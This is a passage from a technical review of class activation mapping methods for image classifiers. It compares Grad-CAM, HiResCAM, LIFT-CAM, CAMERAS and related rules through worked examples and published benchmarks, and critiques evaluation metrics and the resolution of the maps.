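Jung and Oh (2021), in *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping*, treat the channels as players in a game and the class score as the payoff. In the example with two hidden units, the score is 0 with no feature maps, 6 with only the first, 5 with only the second and 3 with both. If the first map is added first, it raises the score by 6, and the second then lowers it by 3. In the other order, the second raises the score by 5, and the first then lowers it by 2. Averaged over the two orders, the first map contributes 2 and the second contributes 1, which add up to the score of 3.

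With 512 channels there are $2^{512}$ subsets, too many to compute the exact values directly. Jung and Oh first estimated them by sampling random orders, which takes hundreds of runs per order. They then proposed LIFT-CAM, which approximates the values in a single backward pass using an older method called DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT compares each unit's output with its output for a reference input, here a layer of zeros. It then divides the whole difference in proportion to the inputs, instead of using only the slope at one point. If the layers after the feature maps are linear, as in a ResNet, the result is exact. In the example, it gives 6 and −3, which are far from the exact values.

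| Rule | Passes per image | Weight of first map | Weight of second map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1 forward, 1 backward | 1.5 | −0.75 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 1 forward, 1 backward | 0.75 | 0 |
| XGrad-CAM | 1 forward, 1 backward | 1.5 | −0.75 |
| Ablation-CAM | 1 forward, then 1 per channel | −0.67 | −1 |
| Eigen-CAM | 1 forward | 1 | 0 |
| LIFT-CAM | 1 forward, 1 backward | 6 | −3 |
| Exact Shapley values | 1 for each subset of channels | 2 | 1 |

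The table applies the rules to this example, except for Score-CAM and Opti-CAM, which need an actual image. Most of the rules highlight only the top-left cell, Ablation-CAM highlights nothing, and the exact Shapley values highlight both the top-left cell and the right-hand column. The example is deliberately awkward, but it shows that the rules measure different things.

On VGG-16, Jung and Oh compared each method's weights with Shapley values estimated from 10,000 random orders of the channels. On ImageNet images, the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights are proportional, was 0.980 for LIFT-CAM, 0.972 for Ablation-CAM, 0.489 for Grad-CAM and 0.195 for Score-CAM. They take this as support for LIFT-CAM. The low figure for Grad-CAM doesn't show that its weights are wrong, because they measure the change in score per unit of a channel's activity, whereas a Shapley value also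 includes how active the channel is.

This is a problem because the formula multiplies the weight by the feature map, which counts the activity twice. In a network where CAM applies, the Shapley value of channel $k$ is $w^c_k F_k$, its weight times its pooled value, so LIFT-CAM's map is $\sum_k w^c_k F_k A^k$ instead of CAM's $\sum_k w^c_k A^k$. If a channel becomes twice as active, its contributions to the score and to CAM's map double, but its contribution to LIFT-CAM's map quadruples. LIFT-CAM's map, unlike CAM's, therefore generally doesn't divide up the class score exactly.

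Cai avoids this by treating positions rather than channels as the players. Each player is one cell of the grid, with the values of all channels at that cell. If a linear approximation to the score is good enough, a cell's Shapley value is the sum over channels of gradient times activity. These values form HiResCAM's map, and averaging the gradients over positions first gives Grad-CAM's map. Cai's method, ShapleyCAM, uses a better approximation that includes second derivatives, which measure how the gradients change. It needs one more backward pass than Grad-CAM and took 40 minutes on the 50,000 images.

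The improvement on ResNet-50 is tiny, with the two methods within 0.2 points of each other on all six of Cai's measures. This is expected because the layers after the feature maps in such a network are linear, so the class score's second derivatives are zero and add nothing. The small difference comes from Cai's payoff, the class score plus the logarithm of the class probability.

The choice of which output to differentiate may matter more than the second derivatives. Cai proves that a Grad-CAM map computed from the probability, before the ReLU, is a weighted sum of differences between the map for the chosen class and the maps for the other classes. Subtracting the other maps removes regions that support every class equally. But when the network is almost certain, the gradients of the probability vanish and the map fades out, as happened for a picture of an axolotl with a probability above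 $1-10^{-15}$. Adding the class score to the probability prevents this, and any of the gradient rules could use this sum.

*Overview of Class Activation Maps for Visualization Explainability* (Pham, 2023) describes Recipro-CAM, which also works by position but uses no gradients. It keeps one cell of the layer at a time, sets the rest to zero and records the class score. A ResNet-50 grid has 7×7 cells, so this takes 49 short runs, far fewer than testing every channel would need.

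### Scoring the maps

To compare rules, researchers mostly mask the image and see how the network responds. Two common scores start by multiplying the image by its heat map, as Lerma and Lucas did. Let $Y$ be the probability of the class for the full image and $O$ the probability for the masked one. Average drop is the mean of

$$\frac{\max(0,\,Y-O)}{Y}\times 100$$

over all images, and lower is better. If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the drop is 25%; if it rises, the drop counts as zero. Increase in confidence, or average increase, is the percentage of images for which $O$ is larger than $Y$.

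Deletion removes pixels from most to least important according to the map and plots the class probability as they are removed. Insertion starts with an empty or blurred image and adds the most important pixels first. The score is the area under the curve, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion. These two scores depend only on the order of the pixels, so making the whole map brighter doesn't change them.

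All four scores depend on how a network responds to damaged photographs. A map also scores better on the first two when it keeps more of the image, which Poppi and colleagues demonstrated with a method they called Fake-CAM. Its map is 1 everywhere except in the top-left cell, where it is 0. The map is the same for every image and class, so it contains no information about the network. Multiplying a photograph by this map removes only the top-left corner.

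| Method, on VGG-16 | Average drop (lower is better) | Average increase (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-CAM | 0.15 | 45.51 | 32.87 | 35.70 |
| Grad-CAM | 66.42 | 5.92 | 11.12 | 19.56 |
| XGrad-CAM | 73.84 | 4.09 | 11.59 | 14.95 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 32.88 | 20.10 | 8.82 | 36.60 |
| Score-CAM | 26.13 | 24.75 | 9.52 | 47.00 |

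Fake-CAM had the best average drop on all six networks in the study. Poppi and colleagues write that it also had the best average increase on every network, but their figures show Score-CAM ahead on ResNet-101 and ResNeXt-101. The deletion metric correctly ranked Fake-CAM last on every network. Insertion was less reliable, since it ranked Fake-CAM above Grad-CAM on VGG-16.

The result also casts doubt on comparisons between real methods. Grad-CAM++ ignores negative gradients and tends to produce larger bright areas, so it keeps more of the image and would score better on average drop even if its weights were no more accurate. Score-CAM and Opti-CAM have an advantage because they choose their weights by masking the image and checking the class score, which is nearly the same procedure as the test.

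Poppi and colleagues propose a replacement called ADCC, the harmonic mean of three quantities. The first is coherency, the correlation between the map of the original image and the map of the masked image. The other two are 1 minus complexity, where complexity is the average brightness of the map, and 1 minus average drop:

$$\mathrm{ADCC} = 3\left(\frac{1}{\text{coherency}} + \frac{1}{1-\text{complexity}} + \frac{1}{1-\text{average drop}}\right)^{-1}$$

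ADCC is a harmonic mean, so it is low if any one of its parts is low. Fake-CAM has almost the highest possible complexity, so its ADCC is 0.01 out of 100. Among the real methods, Score-CAM had the highest ADCC on VGG-16 and the three ResNets, and Grad-CAM had the highest on the two ResNeXt networks.

ADCC fixes the problem of oversized maps, but a smaller uninformative map could still score well. For example, a fixed bright disc in the middle of every image would have perfect coherency because it never changes. If its average brightness were 25% and its average drop 30%, which is plausible because photographers tend to centre their subject, its ADCC would be about 80. Only one result in the study was higher, Score-CAM's 81.66 on VGG-16. None of ADCC's three parts measures whether the map is related to the network's computation.

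### Does any rule win?

The published rankings disagree even when the network, the image collection and the score are nominally the same. Poppi and colleagues tested VGG-16 on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, while Jung and Oh tested it on a random 1,000 of them.

| Method | Average drop, Poppi and colleagues | Average drop, Jung and Oh | Increase, Poppi and colleagues | Increase, Jung and Oh |
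|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 66.42 | 31.89 | 5.92 | 24.0 |
| XGrad-CAM | 73.84 | 31.36 | 4.09 | 25.0 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 32.88 | 30.53 | 20.10 | 23.1 |
| Score-CAM | 26.13 | 29.91 | 24.75 | 22.8 |

The two rankings are exact opposites on increase in confidence. The differences in Jung and Oh's column are small enough that another 1,000 images might change the order, but chance can't explain why Grad-CAM scores 5.92 in one study and 24.0 in the other. The most likely cause is a detail of the set-up, such as whether the feature maps come from before or after the last pooling step. In Cai's tests, which used a different payoff, XGrad-CAM's average drop on VGG-16 was only 20.42. Readers therefore can't learn much from a gap between two methods in one paper unless they know the set-up in detail.

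Cai also included random channel weights between −1 and 1, a useful baseline. On ResNet-50, the average drop was 67.35 for random weights, compared with 13.84 for Grad-CAM, 14.27 for Grad-CAM++ and 13.85 for ShapleyCAM. The scores are evidently useful for distinguishing sensible rules from random weights, but much less so for choosing among the sensible rules.

Luque-Cerpa, Polgreen and colleagues (2025), in *Metric-Guided Synthesis for Class Activation Mapping*, accept that the best rule depends on the score, so they use a program to find a rule for whichever score the user picks. Their system, SyCAM, starts with Grad-CAM's weights, versions that keep only the largest of those weights, and the weights of Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM. It adds and multiplies these in different combinations, tests each new formula on a set of images, and keeps the best one found within a time limit, usually 24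 hours.

For average drop on VGG-16, SyCAM arrived at a formula that the researchers identify with Grad-CAM++ when only gradients were available. With all the ingredients, it settled on the sum of Score-CAM's and Ablation-CAM's weights, which reduced the average drop from Score-CAM's 16.2% to 15.6%. The researchers also compared four existing rules on 3,925 images from ten ImageNet classes. They used versions of deletion and insertion that replace patches with a blurred copy and measure the change in the class score, so higher is better for both. With 30 patches, the best existing rules were:

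| Network | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM (0.6075) | Grad-CAM (0.5435) |
| VGG-16 | Ablation-CAM (0.3523) | Score-CAM (0.1422) |
| VGG-19 | Ablation-CAM (0.3454) | Score-CAM (0.1422) |

No rule scores best in every comparison, and the best one can change with the settings. Replacing 10 patches instead of 30 put Ablation-CAM ahead of Grad-CAM on deletion for ResNet-50. SyCAM's formulas matched or beat the best existing rule in each of these six comparisons, by at most 0.006. The search and the comparison also appear to use the same images, which would favour the new formulas.

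Luque-Cerpa and colleagues' last experiment shows the danger of choosing a rule by its score. They trained a ResNet-50 to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays and used SyCAM to find rules whose maps agree with outlines of the infected areas. One measure of agreement was the share of the map's brightness inside the outline. The rule found for this measure raises Grad-CAM's weights to the fifth power, so that a few channels dominate, and it increased the share from 15.7% to 16.1%. The researchers acknowledge that such measures assume the network bases its decision on the infected area. If it relied on something else in the X-ray, a rule chosen this way could make the map look more medically sensible while hiding what the network had used.

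## Why are the maps coarse, and does finer resolution help?

The last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 has a 7×7 grid for a 224×224-pixel image, so each cell corresponds to a square 32 pixels wide. Whatever weights a method uses, it has 49 numbers to spread over 50,176 pixels. *CAMERAS* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2021) points out that interpolation therefore produces 99.9% of the values in the finished heat map. With VGG-16's 14×14 grid, interpolation still produces over 99%.

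### What the enlargement hides

Suppose one cell of a 7×7 grid has a value of 1 and the rest are zero. After bilinear interpolation, the map peaks at the centre of that cell's square and fades to zero at the centres of the neighbouring squares, 32 pixels away. This makes a soft spot 64 pixels wide, more than a quarter of the image's width. The spot looks the same whether the cell responded to an eye 5 pixels wide or to a whole face. Its smooth edges come only from the interpolation, though they can look like a careful outline. Fewer readers would be misled if the cells were shown as plain squares, although the map would look cruder.

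The spot may also be slightly out of place. Enlargement typically puts the peak in the middle of the cell's square, but the cell's receptive field can have its centre elsewhere, depending on how the network pads the edges of the image. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* gives the centre as

$$c = uS - P + \frac{r-1}{2}$$

where $u$ is the cell's position in its row or column, counting from zero, $S$ is the spacing between cells in pixels, $P$ is the accumulated padding and $r$ is the width of the receptive field. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *receptive field*, the software library that goes with the article, list values of 32, 239 and 483 for ResNet-50. The first cell's receptive field therefore has its centre at pixel 2, while the middle of its square is at about pixel 16. For one version of MobileNet, a small network, the centre is at pixel 31. An error of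 half a cell hardly matters for a hen that fills the picture, but it could move the highlight off a small object.

### How much of the image affects one cell

The receptive field of a ResNet-50 cell is 15 times as wide as the cell's own square, though the pixels near the field's centre matter most. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) measure each pixel's effect on a cell by the gradient of the cell's value with respect to that pixel. They define the effective receptive field as the region whose pixels have a non-negligible effect.

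The simplest case is a single row of pixels and filters of width 3 whose weights are all 1. After two layers, a cell depends on five pixels, which reach it by 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 paths. With more layers, these counts approach a bell curve. For $n$ layers of width $k$, the receptive field and the standard deviation of the curve are

$$r = n(k-1)+1, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}}$$

Twenty layers of width 3 give a receptive field of 41 pixels, and the effective receptive field has a standard deviation of 3.7 pixels. With eighty layers, these figures are 161 and 7.3, so making the network four times as deep roughly quadruples the receptive field but only doubles the effective one. The derivation assumes that every layer uses the same filter and leaves out the ReLUs, but Luo and colleagues also found nearly bell-shaped effective receptive fields in networks with random weights and ReLUs.

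Training can widen the effective field. When Luo and colleagues trained a ResNet to label the pixels of street scenes, the effective field of its cells grew from about 100 pixels across to about 150. The theoretical field was 505 pixels wide. Neighbouring cells were 16 pixels apart, so after training each cell depended on an area about nine times as wide as its own square. The ratio may well differ for an ImageNet classifier, but an area several squares wide is probably typical.

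The maps are coarse because the cells are widely spaced and because a wide area of the image affects each one. A finer grid reduces the spacing but doesn't necessarily narrow that area. If a cell is bright, its channels responded to something in the area, probably near the centre but not necessarily inside the cell's own square.

### Evidence that a finer grid helps

Zhou and colleagues compared the original GoogLeNet, which has a 7×7 grid, with their rebuilt version, which has a 14×14 grid. The top-5 localisation error was 49.34% for the original and 43.00% for the rebuilt version, a difference they attribute to resolution.

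Rebuilding the network changed more than the grid. Removing the last convolutional layers also narrowed the receptive fields, and the added layer and further training may themselves have helped. Both networks also used the same threshold for drawing boxes, 20% of the map's maximum, though another threshold might have suited the coarse grid better. If the software applies the threshold after enlarging the map, a single bright cell produces a box about 51 pixels wide on the coarse grid and 26 on the fine one.

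The rebuilt network classified images less accurately, which put it at a disadvantage in the comparison. Most of this effect disappears if we divide the share of images where both the class and the box are right by the share where the class is right. The table does this for the paper's top-1 figures.

| Network | Grid | Correct box, among correctly classified images |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, original | 7×7 | 59% |
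| GoogLeNet, rebuilt | 14×14 | 67% |
| GoogLeNet, rebuilt with max pooling | 14×14 | 66% |
| VGGnet, rebuilt | 14×14 | 64% |
| AlexNet, rebuilt | 13×13 | 67% |

All four networks with finer grids did better than the original GoogLeNet, including AlexNet, a much weaker classifier. AlexNet's figure probably benefits because the images it classifies correctly are mostly the easier ones. All four networks were also rebuilt, which may have had an effect, but the table makes resolution a more convincing explanation than the single comparison does.

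### Using earlier layers

Earlier layers have finer grids, so using them gives a finer map without rebuilding the network. In VGG-16, the grid is 28×28 one pooling step back from the last convolutional layer and 56×56 two steps back. But Grad-CAM's maps get worse at earlier layers, which Selvaraju and colleagues attribute to smaller receptive fields and to channels that respond to simpler, local patterns.

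Grad-CAM's single weight per channel makes this worse. Suppose an early channel responds to thin vertical lines, and a photograph shows a cat's whiskers next to a wire fence. In a row of four cells, the channel's values are 3, 0, 0 and 3, with the whiskers on the left and the fence on the right. The gradients for "cat" are 0.4, 0, 0 and −0.2. Grad-CAM averages them to 0.05 and gives the whiskers and the fence the same value, 0.15, even though the fence lowers the cat score.

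LayerCAM, which Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, in *LayerCAM*, introduced, gives each cell its own weight, namely its gradient if that is positive and zero otherwise:

$$L_c(i,j) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}\big(g^k_{ij}\big)\,A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

In the example, the whiskers now get 1.2 and the fence gets zero. This makes early layers much more usable, so Jiang and colleagues merge maps from several layers, taking the rough location from the late ones and the detail from the early ones. They report better results than existing methods at locating objects and labelling pixels, but these results are weak evidence about what the classifier relied on.

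LayerCAM also shares Grad-CAM++'s weakness of ignoring negative gradients. At the last layer of a network like ResNet-50, all cells of a channel have the same gradient, so LayerCAM only drops the channels with negative weights, and the grid stays 7×7. Finer detail has to come from earlier layers, and someone must choose which ones to use and how to merge them. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Shallow Feature Matters for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, warn that background noise easily drowns out early features when a method merges them in the conventional way. Jalwana and colleagues also object to using a separate gradient for every cell, because gradients can change sharply after a small change in activity. Averaging them, as Grad-CAM does, loses detail but removes some of this gradient noise.

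### Multiplying by a pixel map

Selvaraju and colleagues instead got the detail from gradients at the image's pixels. Guided Backpropagation carries the gradient of the class score back to the image, setting negative gradients to zero at each ReLU. This produces a fine-grained picture of edges and textures. Guided Grad-CAM enlarges the Grad-CAM map to the size of the image and multiplies it by this picture, pixel by pixel. For the photograph of a cat and a dog, the result for "tiger cat" shows the cat's stripes, ears and eyes and leaves out the dog.

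The method provides little evidence that the stripes raised the score for "tiger cat", although the picture seems to show this. Selvaraju and colleagues note that Guided Backpropagation gives nearly identical pictures for the two animals' classes. The picture therefore highlights the cat rather than the dog almost entirely because of the coarse Grad-CAM grid, while the stripes come from Guided Backpropagation, which would show them for either class. The Grad-CAM map changes only gradually within the square of the image that one cell covers, so the fine pattern there is largely that of Guided Backpropagation.

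Guided Grad-CAM's added detail barely improved the match with occlusion maps. The method also fails randomisation tests, which check whether scrambling the network's weights changes the map. It is useful for seeing which edges lie inside the highlighted region, but those edges may not be the reason for the network's decision.

### Enlarging the image first

In CAMERAS, Jalwana and colleagues still use the last layer, but they enlarge the image in seven steps, up to about 1,000 pixels wide, and run the network at each size. If the predicted class stays the same, they record the last layer's feature maps and gradients and resize both to the original 224 pixels. They then average the maps and the gradients separately across sizes, multiply the two averages position by position, add up the channels, and apply a ReLU.

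At the largest size, ResNet-50's last layer has about 31 cells in each direction, so each cell spans roughly 7 pixels of the original image. The receptive field is still 483 pixels wide in the enlarged image, but that covers only about 108 pixels of the original. CAMERAS therefore reduces both sources of coarseness. It also keeps a separate gradient for each position, and averaging over several sizes smooths out some of the noise.

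The researchers tested it with the original pointing game. The first row shows the result of always pointing at the centre of the image.

| Method | PASCAL VOC, VGG-16 | PASCAL VOC, ResNet-50 | COCO, VGG-16 | COCO, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the image | 69.6% | 69.6% | 27.8% | 27.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6% | 90.4% | 54.2% | 57.3% |
| CAMERAS | 86.2% | 94.2% | 55.4% | 69.9% |

CAMERAS did much better than Grad-CAM with ResNet-50, especially on COCO's cluttered scenes, but the two were almost level with VGG-16. The paper calls the improvement consistent, which the first column contradicts. The pointing game uses only one point of each map, so it can't measure how sharp the rest is. Jalwana and colleagues propose a score for that. They multiply the image by the map, take the probability the network then gives the correct class, and divide it by the map's average brightness. A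 map with an average brightness of 0.25 that preserves a probability of 0.8 scores 3.2. On ResNet, CAMERAS averaged 3.20 and Grad-CAM 2.33, so the CAMERAS maps were more compact for the probability they preserved.

Finer maps can show which object a network associates with a label when coarse maps leave this unclear. In a photograph of a cup of chocolate sauce with a spoon, the CAMERAS map for the Inception network showed that the network associated the label "chocolate sauce" with the spoon. Two methods that search for the best mask had already found this, but only after researchers adjusted the methods' settings for that image.

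The main drawback is that the map no longer describes only the original decision. A network that learned from 224-pixel images may respond to other patterns when every object is more than four times as wide, even if it still predicts the same class. Jalwana and colleagues argue that larger inputs make the map more accurate because interpolation has fewer gaps to fill. This holds only if the network responds in the same way at every size, so that the grids from different sizes are samples of one underlying map. The experiments don't include Grad-CAM on the enlarged images, so some of the improvement may come from making small objects easier to recognise. The method is also much slower than Grad-CAM, because the largest image has 20 times as many pixels as the original.

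### Vision transformers

Many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which have no convolutional feature maps. A typical one cuts a 224-pixel image into 14×14 patches, each 16 pixels wide, and turns every patch into a token, a list of several hundred numbers. A further token, the class token, has no place in the image. In each layer, attention updates every token with information from the others. In simplified form,

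$$t_i' = t_i + \sum_j a_{ij}\,V t_j$$

where $t_i$ is token $i$, $V$ is a learned matrix, and the attention weights $a_{ij}$ determine how much token $i$ takes from token $j$.

To apply Grad-CAM, the software puts the patch tokens back into their 14×14 arrangement and treats each position in a token's list of numbers as a channel. If the classifier uses only the class token, the patch tokens that leave the last layer don't affect the score, so their gradients are zero and the map is blank. In that case, the software has to use the tokens that enter the last layer, or earlier ones. Token values can also be negative, unlike the values in ordinary feature maps, which a ReLU keeps at zero or above. A negative value multiplied by a negative weight looks like positive evidence, and the ReLU at the end of Grad-CAM doesn't remove it.

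Attention also weakens the link between a token and its patch. In a convolutional network the receptive field grows gradually, but a transformer's token can take in information from the opposite corner of the image in the first layer. The term $t_i$ in the formula carries each token's earlier content forward, which helps preserve the layout but doesn't guarantee it. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) reports that in several trained transformers, a few tokens from plain background patches had unusually large values, and the network used them for internal computations instead of to represent the patch. A map built from such tokens can show bright specks on an empty sky. These artefacts disappeared when the networks were trained with registers, which are extra tokens with no place in the image.

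Another approach is to use the attention weights, which the network computes anyway. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, Innani, You and colleagues (2026) caution that these weights show correlation rather than causation, and that combining many layers and attention heads (parallel sets of weights) gives diffuse maps that are hard to interpret. They recommend looking at heads and layers separately first, then checking the result with a gradient-based method such as the one by Chefer and colleagues, which makes the map specific to a class by weighting the attention by the gradient of the class score. This map still has one value per patch, so it is no finer than the token grid.

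### When small structures matter

In pathology, coarse maps can miss important detail, because a diagnosis may depend on the nuclei of individual cells. A digital slide of tissue can contain billions of pixels, so software usually cuts it into patches and classifies those. At half a micrometre per pixel, a common scanning resolution, a nucleus 8 micrometres across is 16 pixels wide. One square of a patch's 7×7 map could hold four such nuclei, and stitching the patch maps together to cover the whole slide doesn't make the squares smaller.

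Innani and colleagues, who reviewed over 100 studies, warn that CAM can miss subtle features of nuclei and that Grad-CAM is poor at locating several instances of the same thing, such as scattered dividing cells. They advise researchers to report which layer a Grad-CAM map comes from and to check CAM's regions against finer methods or experts' annotations. But the detail in some finer, gradient-based pixel maps can reflect the texture left by a particular scanner or stain, so they also recommend testing whether the maps stay the same across scanners and hospitals.

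Better resolution could narrow a highlight from a patch of tissue to a single nucleus. A pathologist would then know where the evidence was, but not whether the score rose because the nucleus was large or because it had taken up a lot of stain. A finer grid can't separate size from staining because both are properties of the same pixels. According to the review, attribution maps show "where" and "how much" but not "why".

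## Do the highlighted regions match what the network used?

In some networks, Grad-CAM highlights regions the network did not use, even at the last convolutional layer, because it gives every cell of a feature map the same weight.

### What averaging does to the highlight

Take a network with one feature map of 2×2 cells and a final layer that has a separate weight for each cell:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}2 & 2\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad w = \begin{pmatrix}4 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

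The class score is 4×2 = 8, and all of it comes from the top-left cell. The top-right cell is equally active, but its weight is zero, so its value doesn't affect the score. The gradients are the weights, and their mean is 1, so Grad-CAM multiplies the whole feature map by 1 and gives both top cells a value of 2.

Averaging can also hide evidence against the class, as it did with the fence beside the cat's whiskers. Within each feature map, Grad-CAM can only reproduce the pattern of activity or reverse it. A real network has hundreds of feature maps, so the errors may partly cancel when Grad-CAM adds the maps together, but this isn't guaranteed.

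The problem affects networks such as VGG-16, whose fully connected layers treat each cell separately, and it can affect the earlier layers of any network. It doesn't arise at the last layer of networks where CAM applies, because Grad-CAM reproduces CAM's map there.

### Multiplying cell by cell

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed a simple repair. HiResCAM skips the averaging and multiplies each cell by its own gradient:

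$$L_c(i,j) = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\,A^k_{ij}$$

In the example, the top-left cell now gets 8 and the others get zero. The rule resembles LayerCAM's but keeps negative gradients, so it would give the fence −0.6 instead of zero. The name HiResCAM, short for high-resolution class activation mapping, is slightly misleading because the grid has as many cells as Grad-CAM's.

For a network with a single fully connected layer after the last convolution, there is a short proof that the map is right. Write $w^{c,k}_{ij}$ for the weight of one cell and $b_c$ for the bias. The class score is

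$$S_c = b_c + \sum_k\sum_{i,j} w^{c,k}_{ij}A^k_{ij}$$

The gradient of the score with respect to a cell is that cell's weight. HiResCAM's value at a position is therefore the sum of the score's terms for that position, and the whole map adds up to the score minus the bias. CAM has the same property, but it requires global average pooling. In networks with that pooling, HiResCAM and Grad-CAM both give CAM's map at the last layer, apart from a constant factor. Draelos and Carin count ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets among these networks, so many people who use Grad-CAM already get the faithful map.

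The proof fails when a network has several fully connected layers with ReLUs between them. In the earlier example with two hidden units, the score was 3, and HiResCAM would give 6 to the top-left cell and −1.5 to each cell on the right. These values add up to the score, but deleting the top-left cell raises the score to 5 instead of lowering it. Draelos and Carin say that HiResCAM has no guarantee for such networks and that they know of no gradient-based method that has one. For sensitive uses, they recommend building the network with one fully connected layer.

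### How far the two methods differ on photographs

Draelos and Carin needed networks where the methods' maps could differ, so they removed global average pooling from a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 and gave each a single fully connected layer. They trained both networks further on 7,087 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012 and a related collection. They then measured the distance between each method's maps and the locations the network had used, for 20 kinds of object in 1,449 test photographs.

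HiResCAM's distance was zero for every class, as it had to be, because the proof above shows that the "locations used" are the HiResCAM map itself. Grad-CAM's distances are more informative. On the ResNet, they ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes, so the size of the error depends a good deal on the class. However, the units have no obvious meaning, and the table doesn't show how often the error would mislead a reader.

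Draelos and Carin came closer to that question in an experiment with crowd workers. They picked 250 image-class pairs and showed workers the two ResNet maps for each pair side by side, without naming the methods. They asked which highlight was bigger, which was smoother or rounder, and which was more focused on the named object. Five people answered each question for each pair, and 42 workers gave 3,750 answers in total.

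The workers more often judged Grad-CAM's highlight smoother than HiResCAM's for all 20 classes, bigger for 16, and more focused on the object for 18. For sofas, they judged Grad-CAM more focused in 80% of answers and HiResCAM in 13%. But for potted plants, they judged HiResCAM's highlight bigger in 68% of answers. In one photograph of a potted plant, Grad-CAM highlighted only the plant, while HiResCAM showed that other parts of the picture had also raised the score.

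Someone choosing between the methods by eye would therefore tend to pick the map that matches the network's computation less closely. Draelos and Carin suggest that averaging overemphasizes a few feature maps that happen to cover much of the object. This explanation is plausible but not established, because they base it on worked examples of single images.

The error can matter more in medicine. Draelos and Carin also show maps for a network trained to detect abnormalities in chest CT scans. For two lung findings, HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, while Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall. A radiologist who saw only the Grad-CAM maps might have rejected the network for a mistake it hadn't made. Two chosen examples can't show how common the error is.

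### A network that cannot use part of the image

HiResCAM's advantage in those comparisons follows from a proof about one type of network. Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested the methods on a more complicated network. They first made sure that one part of the image couldn't affect the score, so any highlight there must be wrong.

They begin with a theorem about a small network with random weights. It has one convolutional layer with $V$ filters, then max pooling, then one layer of weights. All weights that connect to the lower half of the pooled feature maps are zero. If $V$ is greater than 20, then the expected value of a Grad-CAM cell, averaged over the random weights, is at least

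$$\frac{V-20}{\sqrt{V}}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\,\lVert m\rVert$$

Here $h\times w$ is the size of a feature map, $h'\times w'$ is its size after pooling, and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the random weights. The last term, $\lVert m\rVert$, is the square root of the summed squares of the pixel values in the patch under the cell, and it is the only term that depends on the cell's position. A bright patch in the lower half therefore has the same guaranteed minimum as an equally bright patch in the upper half, even though the network ignores the lower patch.

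Part of this result comes from the ReLU at the end of Grad-CAM. With random weights, a cell's weighted sum is as likely to be negative as positive, but the ReLU sets negative values to zero, so the average has to be positive. The theorem shows that Grad-CAM can't distinguish the two halves, because each channel weight applies to the whole feature map. It doesn't predict a bright lower half in every picture, because a positive average doesn't require one.

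To test whether training removes the problem, Taimeskhanov and colleagues trained a version of VGG-16 on ImageNet. They left out the last pooling step, which gave a 14×14 grid, and kept every weight from the lower nine rows of that grid to the first fully connected layer at zero. They traced the receptive fields back to the image and found that the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, could not affect any class score. The network still classified 66.5% of validation images correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the mask. The masked network was therefore still a realistic classifier, probably because photographers seldom put the subject at the very bottom of the picture.

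Each test image contains two animals of the same species, one in the visible part and one at the bottom. Each STACK-MIX image joins the top of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom of another. For STACK-GEN, an image generator drew one animal stacked on top of another. Each set has 100 images. The score is the norm (the square root of the sum of squares) of the map's bottom 54 rows, as a percentage of the norm of the whole map.

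| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Score-CAM | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0% | 20.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8% | 22.8% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7% | 32.0% |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7% | 55.8% |

Each percentage is the square root of the bottom region's share of the map's summed squares, not its share of the highlight. A uniform map would score 49%, the square root of 24%, and a map that scores 22.7% has only about 5% of its summed squares at the bottom. Grad-CAM did much better than a uniform map, while Eigen-CAM, which ignores the class, did slightly worse. But a correct map would score zero, and no method with a single weight per channel did. Running the network again for each channel, as Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM do, hardly helped.

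The researchers designed these images to provoke the error by including a second animal that activates the same channels as the first. In a photograph with an empty foreground, Grad-CAM would have less activity to highlight at the bottom. The test is most relevant to pictures with several similar objects, where Grad-CAM can highlight all of them even when the network relied on only one.

Despite HiResCAM's perfect score, most of the area it leaves blank can still affect the class score. The classifier can use only the top five rows of cells, so the map is blank over the lower 61% of the image, but only 24% of the image has no influence. The band in between, more than a third of the image, can affect the class score because it lies in the receptive fields of cells higher up. The proof for HiResCAM applies to cells of the last layer and does not extend to pixels, because a cell can respond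 to pixels outside the area it is drawn over.

Tampering can make the maps even worse. Taimeskhanov and colleagues cite an attack by Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), who fine-tuned networks to make their Grad-CAM maps unreliable. A sensible map is therefore poor evidence about a network whose supplier has a reason to hide how it works.

### Scrambling the network

Researchers can check whether a map depends on what a network has learned without building a special network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, and the tests became a common check for new methods.

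The parameter test replaces the learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and makes a new map at each stage. The label test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains the network again until it fits more than 95% of the shuffled labels. This network has memorised its training images and does no better than guessing on new ones. If a method produces much the same map for the original network as for one with random weights or one trained on shuffled labels, the map can't explain what the original network learned.

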